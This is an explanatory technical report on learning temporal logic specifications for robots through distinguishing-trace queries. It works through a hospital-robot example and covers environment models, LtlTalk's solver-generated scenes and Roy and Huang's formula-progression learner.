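# Distinguishing traces that a robot or agent can execute: adding an environment model to specification queries

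## What a distinguishing trace is, and why it may be impossible to perform

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for describing how things change over time. Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 as a way to specify computer programs, and roboticists now use it to write requirements for robots, such as surveying every room, recharging between rounds, and staying off a certain floor. A planner can compute a plan that satisfies such a formula, and a checker can test whether a finished behaviour satisfies it. But someone has to write the formula first, and people often make mistakes when they do.

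Even a short English requirement can be ambiguous, as Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues (2019) show in *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions*. A robot that must "visit the kitchen and the office" may be free to choose the order, or may have to visit the kitchen first. An expert who wants the kitchen first might write a formula for "at some point the kitchen, and from there at some point the office". That formula still accepts a robot that enters the office before the kitchen, as long as it returns to the office afterwards. Most of the 441 mission requirements that Menghi and colleagues gathered, nearly all from robot development environments in practical use, turned out to be ambiguous. The difficulty is common enough that Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied people's misconceptions about temporal formulas in *Little Tricky Logic*.

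One way round this is to have the person judge behaviours and leave the formulas to a program. The program keeps several candidate specifications, finds a behaviour that some of them allow and others forbid, and asks the person whether it is acceptable. This is active learning, which *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2010) describes as learning in which the algorithm chooses the data it learns from and an "oracle", such as a human annotator, labels it. But a behaviour computed from the formulas alone may be impossible for any robot in that building to perform.

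### Propositions, traces and operators

An atomic proposition is a statement that is either true or false at a given moment, such as "the robot is in the lab". A labelling function assigns to each state of the robot the set of propositions true in it. As the robot moves, these sets form a sequence called a trace. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) uses a floor plan as its running example. On that floor plan, a robot that leaves its charger in the lab and drives to the kitchen produces the trace {lab, charger, wifi}{lab, wifi}{kitchen, wifi}. Here a new set begins whenever a proposition changes truth value. Other conventions start a new set each time the robot enters a new cell of the map, or at fixed time intervals. The choice matters for any formula that uses "the next step", because the same drive can take three steps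 under one convention and thirty under another.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) builds formulas from propositions, the ordinary connectives (¬ for not, ∧ for and, → for if–then) and a few temporal operators. Take a trace w of n sets, w₀ to wₙ₋₁, and a position i in it:

- p holds at i when p is a member of wᵢ.
- X φ ("next") holds at i when there is a position i + 1 and φ holds there.
- φ U ψ ("until") holds at i when ψ holds at some position j ≥ i and φ holds at every position from i up to, but not including, j.
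- F φ ("eventually") abbreviates true U φ: φ holds at i or somewhere later.
- G φ ("always") abbreviates ¬F¬φ: φ holds at i and everywhere after it.

A trace satisfies a formula when the formula holds at position 0. F ("eventually") includes the present moment, which will be important below.

Pnueli's logic applies to infinite traces. A behaviour shown to a person has to end, so learners of this kind mostly use LTL on finite traces (LTLf), and the clauses above are the finite versions. The syntax is the same, but some meanings change. At the last position, X φ is false for every φ because there is no next position; *LeanLTL* (2025) presents this "strong" next alongside a "weak" one that is true at the end of the trace. The meanings of nested operators change more. On infinite traces, G F p means that p recurs for ever, which is how one would specify a patrol. De Giacomo and Vardi (2013),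 in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, point out that on a finite trace it means only that p holds at the last position, and that F G p means the same. So two formulas that describe different patrols can become indistinguishable because the demonstration has to end.

### Labels that remove candidates

L(φ) is the set of all traces that satisfy φ. The person has a target specification in mind and cannot write it down, but can say whether a given trace is acceptable. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, call asking the person about a trace a membership query. After each answer, the learner deletes every candidate specification that is inconsistent with the answer.

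In their opening example, a robot picks up objects and delivers them. The user wants every pickup to lead to a delivery with no second pickup in between. At one stage, the learner's current guess is G(pickup → F X deliver), which requires only some later delivery, and the other candidate is the formula the user has in mind. The trace {pickup}{pickup}{deliver} satisfies the guess but violates the other candidate, so the user rejects the trace and the learner discards the guess.

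A trace with this property, satisfying one of two candidates and violating the other, is a distinguishing trace. The set of all of them is the specification difference of the pair:

L(φ) △ L(ψ) = (L(φ) ∖ L(ψ)) ∪ (L(ψ) ∖ L(φ)).

Any member of the set makes a useful query, because either answer rules out at least one of the two formulas. If the set is empty, the formulas are equivalent and no query can tell them apart. Finding a member means finding a trace that satisfies (φ ∧ ¬ψ) ∨ (¬φ ∧ ψ). In general, deciding whether an LTLf formula has a satisfying trace is PSPACE-complete, meaning as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Capping the trace's length makes the problem NP-complete. Both results appear in *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026). For formulas of the size people usually have in mind for a robot, the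 search is often quick, and small cases can be done by hand.

### The hospital robot

Suppose a hospital robot starts in room a. Room b is a disinfection room and room c is a ward, and the propositions a, b and c are true when the robot is in the room of that name. Two candidates remain:

- φ = F c: the robot reaches the ward at some point.
- ψ = F(b ∧ F c): the robot is at some point in the disinfection room and, from there, reaches the ward.

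Every trace that satisfies ψ also satisfies φ, so the specification difference consists of the traces that satisfy φ but not ψ. These are exactly the traces that contain c and have no b at or before the last c. The shortest is the one-step trace {c}, in which the robot starts in the ward. This robot starts in a, however, so the first set must be {a}. The trace {a} alone satisfies neither formula. Among two-step traces, {a}{c} and {a}{a, c} both separate the candidates, but the second puts the robot in two rooms at once, which leaves {a}{c}. This trace satisfies φ because its second set contains c, and it violates ψ because b never appears.

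This query has no logical flaw, but the robot cannot execute the trace. The floor plan has only two doors, one between a and b and one between b and c, so the robot cannot get from a to c in one step. The learner has asked a nurse to judge behavior that would require the robot to pass through a wall.

What is missing is an environment model, which describes what the robot can do and what happens when it does. A labelled transition system is enough for the hospital. It consists of a finite set of states, a starting state, the permitted moves between states, and the propositions true in each state. The hospital model has three states, one per room, and each move crosses one door. It leaves out waiting, which would only repeat sets in the trace and wouldn't change whether the trace satisfies either candidate. A trace is feasible if some run of the model E produces it, and L(E) is the set of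 feasible traces. This set includes {a}{b}, {a}{b}{c} and {a}{b}{a}{b}, but not {a}{c}.

A query w that the robot can perform and that still separates the candidates has to satisfy

w ∈ L(E) ∩ (L(φ) △ L(ψ)).

In this hospital, no feasible trace distinguishes the two candidates. Any feasible trace that satisfies F c has a first position where c holds. This is not position 0, because the robot starts in a. The only door into c leads from b, so the robot was in b one step earlier. Hence b holds at that earlier position, c holds at the next, and the trace satisfies ψ too. The candidates have different meanings but agree on every trace this robot can execute. Roy and Huang call such formulas equivalent relative to the environment, and they prove that a learner confined to feasible traces can identify the target only up to this equivalence. They found the same thing in Taxi, a small standard benchmark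 in which a taxi collects a passenger and drops them at a destination. There, "eventually deliver" and "eventually carry the passenger, then deliver" coincide on all feasible traces, because the taxi cannot deliver someone it has not picked up.

Next, let a builder put in a door between a and c. The formulas stay as they were, and the set L(E) grows.

| Trace | F c | F(b ∧ F c) | Feasible without the door | Feasible with the door |
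|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a}{b} | no | no | yes | yes |
| {a}{b}{c} | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| {a}{c} | yes | no | no | yes |
| {a}{c}{b} | yes | no | no | yes |
| {a}{c}{b}{c} | yes | yes | no | yes |

With the door, {a}{c} is in the intersection and the robot can perform it. If the nurse accepts the trace, ψ is ruled out. If she objects that the robot went to the ward without disinfecting, φ is ruled out. The longer trace {a}{c}{b} would work equally well.

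The last row shows a problem with ψ itself. A robot that enters the ward, then disinfects, then enters the ward again satisfies ψ, which is the same mistake as in the kitchen-and-office example of Menghi and colleagues. Their repair is to add a clause, here (¬c U b), which forbids entering the ward until the robot has disinfected. If the learner also has ψ ∧ (¬c U b) as a candidate, the trace {a}{c}{b}{c} distinguishes it from ψ when the door is present. Without the door, no trace the robot can execute distinguishes any of the three formulas, because every route to the ward passes through b first.

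### What an infeasible query costs

The most obvious problem with an impossible trace is that the robot cannot demonstrate it. Instead of watching the robot or a video of it, a person has to interpret a drawing or a line of symbols, and reading the symbols requires some of the expertise that the method was meant to make unnecessary.

They may also find the question senseless. The same problem occurs in active learning with "membership query synthesis", in which the learner invents its examples from scratch. Ko's seminar slides, *Active Learning* (2016), cite a neural network for handwritten characters whose invented images contained no recognisable symbols, only artificial hybrids. Gondara's slides on Settles's survey, also titled *Active Learning*, list image annotation and language processing as awkward cases and add that the approach works better when the annotator is not human. The comparison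 with robots is limited, because nobody can label a hybrid of two letters, whereas a nurse understands "straight from a to the ward" but has difficulty knowing what she is supposed to judge.

This can corrupt the label. In the hospital without the door, suppose the candidates are F c and F b, and the nurse wants F c. The feasible trace {a}{b} and the equally short but infeasible trace {a}{c} both separate them, so a learner that ignores the floor plan may pick {a}{c}. If the nurse says no, meaning that the robot can't do that, the learner deletes F c and keeps F b. The robot then visits the disinfection room and need never go to the ward. A query about {a}{b} would have avoided the misunderstanding, because the nurse's only reason to reject it would be that it never reaches the ward.

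Even a nurse who understands the question as intended may be judging a case that never arises. If the candidates are φ and ψ and there is no door, her verdict on {a}{c} eliminates one formula but doesn't change which of the robot's possible behaviors are acceptable. The verdict would matter if the hospital added the door or moved the robot to a building with a different floor plan. For the robot's current environment, the learner could have returned either formula without asking her.

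### Kinds of environment model

An environment model can be a set of logical constraints instead of a map of rooms. De Giacomo and Vardi write the actions of a classical planning problem as LTLf formulas, which require that an action's precondition held just before it, that its effects hold just after, and that everything else stays as it was. For the hospital without the door, the constraint G(X c → b), together with a start in a alone, is enough to make φ and ψ agree. A finite transition system stores the same kind of information in a graph, while a planning model stores it as action rules from which a planner generates the graph as needed. A Markov decision process adds probabilities for actions with uncertain outcomes. For motion in continuous space, the model may be a graph of sampled movements or the differential equations that govern the robot's position and speed. The model may also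 be a simulator, hand-built or learned from data, which one runs to find feasible traces. Each run is called a rollout. Tumova and colleagues arrange most of these models in a hierarchy, with abstract discrete models for planning over long horizons at the top and differential equations for control at the bottom. The more abstract models are easier to search exhaustively but leave out more of the physical robot, so L(E) may contain spurious traces, which the model permits but the robot cannot carry out.

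## LtlTalk: a solver that chooses the map and the robot's moves together

A learner whose environment model consists of logical constraints can combine the model and the two candidate formulas into one large formula for a solver. LtlTalk, the system presented in *Interactive Synthesis of Temporal Specifications from Examples and Natural Language* (Gavran, Darulova and Majumdar, 2020), finds its queries this way. The user types a command for a simulated robot in a grid world of coloured shapes. If LtlTalk cannot parse the command, the user steers the robot through one example of it. LtlTalk then generates a few candidate formulas and shows the user short scenes to accept or reject until one candidate is left.

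The running example is the command "take one red item from (7,4)". The user drives the robot to tile (7,4) and picks up a red item. The formulas that fit this demonstration include "eventually pick one red item there", "eventually pick one item there" (of any colour), "eventually pick every red item there", and a version of the last that also requires the robot to cross a wet tile first. LtlTalk first shows a scene in which the tile holds only a green triangle and the robot picks it up. The user rejects the scene, which rules out "one item". In the next scene, the tile holds two red items, and the robot reaches it over dry ground and takes one of them. The user accepts the scene, which rules out both "every red item" formulas.

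The tile held a red item during the demonstration and only a green triangle in the first scene. LtlTalk had changed the map.

### From one demonstration to five candidates

A single accepted trace rules out very little, since even the formula "true" fits it. LtlTalk therefore generates negative examples from two assumptions about the user. The first is that the user would have stopped earlier if a shorter part of the demonstration had been enough, so every proper prefix becomes a negative example. The second is that the user would have picked fewer items if fewer had been enough, so a copy of the demonstration with a smaller pick in place of a larger one also becomes a negative example.

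LtlTalk finds formulas that fit these examples by solving a satisfiability problem. A SAT solver takes a formula of true-or-false variables and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist. An SMT solver also handles integers and other kinds of data. LtlTalk uses the SMT solver Z3 and represents the unknown formula as a graph with a limited number of nodes, each containing an operator or a proposition. One set of variables represents which operator is at which node. A second set, written yᵢ,ₜ, represents whether the subformula at node i holds at step t of a given trace. Constraints link the two sets. For example, if node 4 contains F ("eventually") and points to node 2, then y₄,ₜ is true exactly when y₂ is true at step t or later. The top node must be true at step 0 of the demonstration and false at step 0 of every negative example.

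Many formulas pass this test, so LtlTalk also sets Z3 to favour small formulas and formulas whose operators and propositions overlap with the words of the command or their synonyms. By default it collects five candidates, each with at most four distinct subformulas.

### What the solver knows about the world

LtlTalk uses five components to describe a world. The fluents are facts about the current state, such as where the robot is, which tiles are walls, and which items lie on a tile. The actions are moving one tile in any of four directions and picking up items. An invariant φF restricts the fluents at every step (for example, the robot is never inside a wall). A constraint φA defines what each action does, and φinit fixes the initial state. Gavran and colleagues call a finite trace that satisfies all three formulas a world trace, which corresponds to what this report calls a feasible trace.

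Their movement rule has one copy for every tile (i, j) and every direction. For a move of one tile to the right, written mov(1, 0), it is:

G( at(i, j) → X( mov(1, 0) → at(i + 1, j) ∧ ¬wall(i + 1, j) ) )

Each step of a trace contains a state and the action that led to it. If the robot is at (i, j) and the action recorded at the next step is mov(1, 0), a constraint requires that the robot then be on the tile to the right and that this tile not be a wall. The solver therefore never returns a trace in which the robot moves into a wall. Another constraint requires exactly one action per step.

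At the last step of a finite trace, the robot is on some tile but there is no next step, so the rule would fail there on every trace if X were the strong "next" of LTLf. The rule has to apply only between consecutive steps, which means reading its X as the weak "next". The candidate formulas keep the strong "next", since the encoding in the paper's appendix makes X false at the last step.

Gavran (2022), in *Planning and Specification Problems for Multi-Robot Systems, Powered by Formal Methods*, his doctoral thesis, writes the rule slightly differently:

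G( (at(i, j) ∧ ¬wall(i + 1, j)) → X( mov(1, 0) → at(i + 1, j) ) )

Here the wall test is a precondition. If the target tile is a wall, this version does not restrict where the robot ends up, so another constraint has to forbid the move. Otherwise, a solver could "move" the robot into a wall and place it on any free tile in the grid. The same problem arises if the constraints omit a rule about what stays the same, such as that walls do not shift or that picking up an item does not change the robot's position. Every omission adds spurious traces to L(E), and the solver may well return one of them as a query.

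### The query as a satisfiability problem

Suppose ψ₁ and ψ₂ are the two best-ranked candidates. LtlTalk asks Z3 for an initial world and a trace that satisfy φF, φA and

(ψ₁ ∧ ¬ψ₂) ∨ (¬ψ₁ ∧ ψ₂).

Here Z3 uses the known candidate formulas to search for a trace, the reverse of the earlier search, which used known traces to find those formulas.

Any solution would be a valid query, but it could be a long walk through a cluttered room. Z3 therefore minimises the length of the trace and the number of fluents that are true at the start. The second is meant to keep the scene simple to look at. Every tile is exactly one of wall, wet or dry, and the robot is on exactly one tile, so these facts add the same amount to the count for every grid of a given size. Minimising this count therefore mainly removes items that the question doesn't need. It doesn't favour keeping the walls where the user has them.

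The hospital robot is small enough to encode by hand. Let aₜ, bₜ and cₜ mean that the robot is in room a, b or c after t moves, and consider runs of k moves. With doors only between a and b and between b and c, the parts are:

- Start: a₀.
- Room(t), for t = 0, …, k: exactly one of aₜ, bₜ, cₜ is true.
- Move(t), for t = 0, …, k − 1: (aₜ → bₜ₊₁) ∧ (bₜ → aₜ₊₁ ∨ cₜ₊₁) ∧ (cₜ → bₜ₊₁).
- Φₖ, which unrolls F c: c₀ ∨ c₁ ∨ … ∨ cₖ.
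- Ψₖ, which unrolls F(b ∧ F c): the disjunction of bᵢ ∧ cⱼ over all i ≤ j ≤ k.

The query is then any solution of

Start ∧ Room(0) ∧ … ∧ Room(k) ∧ Move(0) ∧ … ∧ Move(k − 1) ∧ (Φₖ ⊕ Ψₖ),

where ⊕ is exclusive or, true when exactly one side is true. It abbreviates the longer condition that LtlTalk uses.

When k = 1, Start makes a₀ true, Move(0) then forces b₁ to be true, and Room(1) makes c₁ false. Φ₁ and Ψ₁ are both false, so the exclusive or is false and the solver finds no solution. When k = 2, the robot ends either in a, where both formulas are false, or in c, where both are true, so there is again no solution. Adding the door between a and c changes the first part of Move(t) to aₜ → bₜ₊₁ ∨ cₜ₊₁ and the last part to cₜ → aₜ₊₁ ∨ bₜ₊₁. The solver can then make a₀ and c₁ true at k = 1, which makes Φ₁ true and Ψ₁ false and gives the query {a}{c}.

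### The same question for a model checker

A model checker takes a model and a formula and either confirms that every run of the model satisfies the formula or returns a run that does not. One can use it to generate queries by giving it a claim one hopes is false. For the hospital, the claim is

F c ↔ F(b ∧ F c),

which holds on a run when the run satisfies both formulas or neither. A counterexample is a run that satisfies exactly one of them, which makes it both feasible and distinguishing. With the extra door, {a}{c} is such a counterexample. Without the door the checker confirms the claim, and its confirmation proves that the candidates are equivalent relative to this environment.

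Many model checkers work with infinite runs. For the hospital with the door, such a checker could return a run in which the robot goes back and forth between a and c forever, which no one could watch in full. The usual remedy is to add a proposition that stays true while the finite trace lasts and is false from then on, and to rewrite both formulas so that they apply only to the part where it is true.

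Gavran and colleagues mention an automaton-based check and repeated SAT solving as standard ways to find a trace that separates two formulas. They chose an optimising solver because a query for a person also has to be short and simple. A model checker stops at any counterexample, which may be longer than necessary unless the checker searches in order of length.

### When the solver finds nothing

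The bounded encoding covers only runs of k moves, so one has to run the solver for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, or let it choose a length up to a limit. If the solver finds no distinguishing trace, there may be none, or the limit may be too low. A model checker that covers all runs can prove that two candidates are equivalent.

Two other candidates for the hospital without the extra door are F(c ∧ F a), which requires the robot to visit the ward and afterwards return to a, and F(c ∧ F(a ∧ F c)), which requires it to then visit the ward again. The shortest run that separates them is {a}{b}{c}{b}{a}, which takes four moves. A solver limited to three moves would not find this run, and a learner that treated the failure as proof of equivalence would keep whichever candidate it already had, so the robot might make every delivery twice.

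The required k depends on how many different situations can arise. Evaluating F c requires remembering only whether c has occurred, which takes two memory states. Evaluating F(b ∧ F c) takes three: nothing yet, b seen, and c seen after b. With three rooms, this gives at most 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 situations. If a distinguishing run repeats a situation, cutting out the loop leaves a shorter run that still distinguishes the formulas. The shortest distinguishing run therefore visits each situation at most once and has at most 17 moves, so finding none up to k = 17 proves that F c and F(b ∧ F c) agree on every feasible trace. Without the extra door, the robot can reach only six of the 18 situations from room a, so k = 5 is enough.

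This argument works for any finite model, but the limit soon becomes too large to use. It is the number of states of the world times a factor that can grow exponentially with the length of the formulas. The grid in LtlTalk's evaluation has 140 tiles, and a state also records what lies on each tile and what the robot carries. A solver cannot unroll the rules that many times. Explicit search through the reachable situations, which Roy and Huang use, needs no limit but must be able to visit them all.

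LtlTalk limits trace length. Gavran and colleagues write that the system may find no distinguishing world either because the candidates are equivalent or because the limit is too small, and that the wrong formula may then enter its stored grammar. LtlTalk sometimes produces equivalent candidates because, as it collects its five formulas, it excludes only exact syntactic repeats of those it has already found. F p and (F p) U p can therefore both make the list although they mean the same, and the solver then searches up to its limit without finding a world that distinguishes them.

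### The map as an unknown

The hospital encoding so far took the doors as given. LtlTalk fixes φF and φA, because they describe how worlds of this kind work, but the solver also has to find φinit, which describes the initial world.

For the hospital, this means replacing the fixed doors with a variable. Let d be true when there is a door between a and c:

Move(t): (aₜ → bₜ₊₁ ∨ (d ∧ cₜ₊₁)) ∧ (bₜ → aₜ₊₁ ∨ cₜ₊₁) ∧ (cₜ → bₜ₊₁ ∨ (d ∧ aₜ₊₁)).

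The variable d has no time index because a door should not appear in the middle of a run. At k = 1 the solver returns d = true together with {a}{c}. The actual building has no such door, but the nurse sees a floor plan in which the robot drives straight from a to the ward. With the constraint ¬d added to describe the actual building, the solver finds no solution at any k. If the solver may also choose the starting room, as in LtlTalk, it doesn't need the door, because in the simplest scene the robot starts in the ward.

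Write Eₘ for the environment model with map m. LtlTalk looks for a pair (m, w) such that

w ∈ L(Eₘ) ∩ (L(ψ₁) △ L(ψ₂)),

and the solver may choose m. The scene is always executable in the world that appears with it. No robot passes through a wall, which deals with the worst kind of query from the earlier hospital example. But the scene need not be executable in the user's own world, and two candidates count as equivalent only if they agree on every map that the rules allow (up to the limit on length).

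Choosing the map as well as the moves helps when two different commands produce the same run in the current world. *Precise but Natural Specifications for Robot Tasks* (Gavran, Boldt and colleagues, 2018) describes this problem in Flipper, an earlier system by an overlapping team, in which users teach a robot new commands by defining them in terms of commands it already knows. A user who wants to define "visit red triangle" may write "move right", because the triangle is one tile to the right in the world on the screen. The two commands produce the same run in that world but different runs in almost any other. Flipper generates alternative definitions with the same run and picks the one whose wording best matches the command. LtlTalk can show the user a world where the two interpretations produce different runs.

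LtlTalk also needs formulas that work on other maps, because it reuses what it learns. From the command "take one red item from 7,4" and its formula, it derives a general rule for commands of the form "take [items] from [place]" and applies that rule on whatever map the user works with next. A formula that was correct only on the map where the user taught it would be a poor basis for such a rule.

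Letting the solver choose the map is harder to justify for a nurse whose robot will only drive around one hospital. If the solver invents a door, her verdict on the trace is as useless as a verdict on an infeasible trace, and the physical robot could not demonstrate the scene. The map of a simulated grid world is easy to change, but matching an invented map in a hospital would require building work. An intermediate version would fix the walls and let the solver rearrange only what people could really rearrange, such as the items on a shelf. The existing method can do this if the actual building's walls are added to the hard constraints and the remaining fluents are left free.

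### Results on ten tasks

Gavran and colleagues tested LtlTalk on ten tasks in a world of 14 × 10 tiles, such as "step into water and then visit (6, 4)" and "get one item from (1, 2) and one from (3, 1)". They ran each task five times because the solver can return different candidates on different runs. LtlTalk found the intended formula in 38 of the 50 runs. On average, it needed 2.4 judgements from the user, who waited 9.6 seconds in total. Most of that time went into building the constraint problem for the initial candidates. Generating a distinguishing scene took under a second on average.

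They also varied the set-up, which gives some idea of what each part contributes. The 16 in the last row is the sum of their results for the individual tasks.

| Set-up | Runs that gave the intended formula |
|---|---|
| Full system | 38 of 50 |
| No questions, top-ranked candidate taken | 15 of 50 |
| No use of the words in the command | 9 of 50 |
| No negative examples from prefixes of the demonstration | 16 of 50 |

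Asking questions more than doubled the success rate. The intended formula was among the five initial candidates in 38 runs, and 38 runs succeeded, so the questioning seems never to have eliminated the correct candidate or chosen a wrong one over it. The other twelve runs failed because the intended formula was not among the candidates, and no choice of query could have fixed that.

Ten of the twelve came from two tasks whose formulas have size five, one more than the limit. When the limit was raised to five, LtlTalk solved one of them. For the other, "get one item from (1, 2) and one from (3, 1)", it returned a formula that requires the items in that order. The demonstration had to pick them up in some order, and the solver chose the ordered formula because it was shorter. "Visit the kitchen and the office" has the same ambiguity. LtlTalk could not ask the user about it because the unordered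 version was not on its list of candidates. A second demonstration fixed the problem.

The size limit also affects the hospital example. LtlTalk has a "before" operator and defines "φ before ψ" as F(φ ∧ X F ψ). For rooms that the robot cannot occupy at the same time, "b before c" means the same as F(b ∧ F c), so it needs the same repair. Adding the clause (¬c U b) produces a formula of size six. With the default limit of four, a nurse could answer every question correctly and still not get this formula.

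Another experiment tried to remove the waiting between questions by including the distinguishing worlds in the constraint problem for the initial candidates. This would have ruled out equivalent candidates from the start (for traces up to a fixed length) and allowed a better choice of which scene to show first. But the average wait for the candidates rose to 70 seconds, and ten attempts reached the time limit of 120 seconds. Judging by the encoding, this was probably because the solver had to find formulas, maps and traces all at once. It has to find only a map and a trace when the formulas are known, and only a formula when the traces are known. Gavran and colleagues went back to generating each scene when it was needed.

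### Who judged the scenes

The evaluation mentions no human participants. Gavran and colleagues wrote the commands, demonstrations and target formulas themselves, and counted a run as successful when it recovered the target. The results therefore show that correct judgements lead to the right formula in a few steps. They don't show whether people judge correctly when a scene takes place on a map they have never seen, or whether a user might reject a scene because of an error in the map rather than the robot's behaviour. Gavran's thesis reports the same numbers and adds no user study.

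The earlier work on Flipper included a user study that tested whether people benefit from extending a command language. Its 31 participants, all with programming experience, solved 21 tasks, and those who could define their own commands needed about half as many words and symbols as those restricted to the built-in language. Flipper let users choose among simulated plans when a command was ambiguous, but it did not construct new worlds to distinguish the interpretations. The paper's conclusion called for techniques that let non-programmers express what they want through examples, which LtlTalk later provided.

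*Interactive Learning from Natural Language* (2022) calls the LtlTalk paper seminal. Like LtlTalk, it combines a sentence, a few demonstrations and questions to the user, but it infers formulas in signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL for continuously varying quantities such as speed or distance. Roy and Huang criticise LtlTalk for computing a small set of candidates once and never extending it as answers come in, so the target may be missing from the beginning.

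## Searching a finite environment completely: Roy and Huang's learner

LtlTalk cannot recover when the intended formula is missing from its short list of candidates. Roy and Huang's learner instead keeps every formula up to a chosen size that agrees with the labels so far, which can be millions of formulas. It compares these candidates two at a time, and for each pair it either finds a feasible trace that separates them or proves that none exists. It needs no solver because it can search a small environment completely.

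### How the learner works through its candidates

The person first labels ten traces, which in an environment come from runs where the agent chose its actions at random. The learner then builds formulas from the bottom up, starting with propositions and their negations and applying operators to the formulas it already has. The size of a formula is the number of nodes in its syntax tree, where a negated proposition counts as one node, so F c has size two and F(b ∧ F c) has size five. A formula becomes a candidate if it classifies every labelled trace correctly. The smallest candidate becomes the hypothesis, the formula the learner would return if it stopped at that point.

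The learner then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a rival, which is any other candidate.
2. It searches for a feasible trace on which the hypothesis and the rival disagree.
3. If no such trace exists, it discards the rival without asking the person anything.
4. If it finds one, it asks the person to label the trace and deletes every candidate that gives the other verdict. If the hypothesis is among the deleted formulas, the rival replaces it.

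The rival can safely replace the hypothesis because the two disagreed on this trace, so the rival agrees with the label. When the comparisons at one size produce no more questions, the learner adds the formulas of the next size that fit all the labels collected so far.

In the hospital without the extra door, suppose the candidates are F b, F c and F(b ∧ F c), and the nurse wants F c. The learner starts with F b as its hypothesis and F c as the rival, finds the trace {a}{b}, and shows it to her. She rejects it because the robot never reaches the ward, so the learner deletes F b. The hypothesis is now F c and the only rival is F(b ∧ F c). No feasible trace separates these two, so the learner discards the rival and returns F c after one question. It would ask the same question and return the same formula if the nurse wanted F(b ∧ F c).

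Step 3 needs the most care because it discards a formula that no label has contradicted. The learner may do this only after establishing that no feasible trace separates the pair.

### What remains of a formula after each step

To search for such a trace, the learner extends runs of the environment one move at a time and tracks what each formula still requires. Bacchus and Kabanza introduced this technique, called formula progression, for their planner TLPlan in *Using temporal logics to express search control knowledge for planning* (2000). TLPlan labels every state it reaches with the part of a temporal formula that the rest of the plan must satisfy. If that part is "false", no continuation can satisfy the formula, so the planner abandons the branch.

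Roy and Huang adapt the rules to finite traces. Write prog(φ, s) for what remains of φ after the trace has contributed the set s. With negations pushed inwards until they apply only to propositions, the main rules are:

- prog(p, s) is true if p is in s, and false otherwise. For ¬p it is the other way round.
- prog(φ ∧ ψ, s) = prog(φ, s) ∧ prog(ψ, s), and likewise for ∨.
- prog(X φ, s) = φ ∧ F true.
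- prog(φ U ψ, s) = prog(ψ, s) ∨ (prog(φ, s) ∧ (φ U ψ)).

The last rule says that either ψ holds now, or φ holds now and the whole "until" formula must still come true later. For F φ, this rule reduces to prog(φ, s) ∨ F φ. For G φ, the corresponding rule is prog(φ, s) ∧ G φ.

The end value of a formula, written fin(φ), is its truth value when no sets remain in the trace. It is 1 for true, ¬p and G φ, and 0 for false, p, X φ, φ U ψ and F φ. For φ ∧ ψ it is the smaller of fin(φ) and fin(ψ), and for φ ∨ ψ it is the larger. So when the trace ends, an "eventually" that is still unmet counts as false, and an "always" that has not been violated counts as true. A trace satisfies a formula exactly when the formula left after progression through all the trace's sets has end value 1.

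Bacchus and Kabanza's older method had no end value. They interpreted formulas over infinite sequences, in which a plan's last state repeats forever, and they pointed out that progression alone cannot determine whether an "eventually" will come true. They didn't need to know this, since they only wanted to prune bad plans early. Their rule also reduces X φ to just φ. On finite traces, Roy and Huang have to add "F true", which holds only if at least one more step follows. The strong "next" is false at the last step, but without "F true", X ¬c would be true there because ¬c has end value 1.

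### The search in the hospital

The search runs over triples, each consisting of an environment state, the remainder of φ and the remainder of ψ. It starts from the initial state, after progressing both formulas through the propositions true there. From each triple, it follows every move the environment permits and progresses both remainders through the new room's propositions. It explores shorter runs before longer ones and visits no triple twice. It stops as soon as the two end values differ, because the run that led there is a distinguishing trace. If both remainders are the same formula, no continuation can separate them, so the search stops following that run.

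With φ = F c and ψ = F(b ∧ F c), the hospital without the extra door gives four triples:

| Run so far | Room | Remainder of φ | Remainder of ψ | End values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a} | a | F c | F(b ∧ F c) | 0, 0 |
| {a}{b} | b | F c | F c ∨ F(b ∧ F c) | 0, 0 |
| {a}{b}{a} | a | F c | F c ∨ F(b ∧ F c) | 0, 0 |
| {a}{b}{c} | c | true | true | 1, 1 |

The set {a} changes neither formula. When the robot enters b, the first half of ψ comes true and leaves F c as one way to satisfy the rest. ψ itself also stays in the remainder because the robot could visit b again later. From b, the robot can go back to a or on to the ward. In the ward, both remainders become true, and the search drops that run. From a, the only move leads back to b with the remainders unchanged, a triple that the search has already reached. No triples are left to explore and the end values never differed, which proves that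 the two formulas agree on every feasible trace, however long.

With the extra door, the robot can also go directly from a to c. Progressing through {c} turns F c into true but leaves F(b ∧ F c) unchanged because b is false. The end values are 1 and 0, so the search returns {a}{c}. No shorter trace distinguishes the two formulas, because the search tries traces in order of length.

In the second and third rows, the remainder F c ∨ F(b ∧ F c) is equivalent to F c, because any trace that satisfies the second part also satisfies the first. If the search had detected this equivalence, it would have stopped after one move. Roy and Huang's implementation simplifies remainders with a few syntactic rules (for instance, it drops a clause that contains another clause), but it does not test whether two different-looking formulas are equivalent, which is itself a hard problem. Missing an equivalence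 adds triples to the search but cannot produce a wrong answer. The simplification also guarantees that a formula has only finitely many remainders, so the search always terminates when the environment has finitely many states.

### Progression compared with automata

The classical method translates each formula into a deterministic finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads a trace one set at a time and accepts or rejects it at the end. To compare two formulas, the method runs their automata side by side and marks each pair of states in which exactly one automaton accepts. A path to a marked pair is a distinguishing trace. Adding the environment's state as a third component keeps the path feasible.

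Both methods explore the same kind of combined machine, because progressed formulas can serve as the states of the automaton, as they do in *On-the-fly Synthesis for LTL over Finite Traces* (2024). The search over triples builds only the parts of that machine it reaches. In the hospital without the extra door, it creates four triples, compared with the six reachable situations counted earlier. *Incremental LTLf Synthesis* (2026) includes a proof that the automaton of a remainder is no larger than that of the original formula, even when the remainder itself is longer, as F c ∨ F(b ∧ F c) is.

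The worst case for both methods is doubly exponential in the length of the formulas. This seldom matters for short formulas, and *DeepDFA* (2026) describes the automata for LTLf formulas as often quite small in practice. The size of the environment has a milder effect. For a given pair of formulas, the upper limit on the number of triples grows only in proportion to the number of rooms. De Giacomo and Vardi note that in the related problem of model checking, too, any exponential complexity comes from the formula and not from the transition system.

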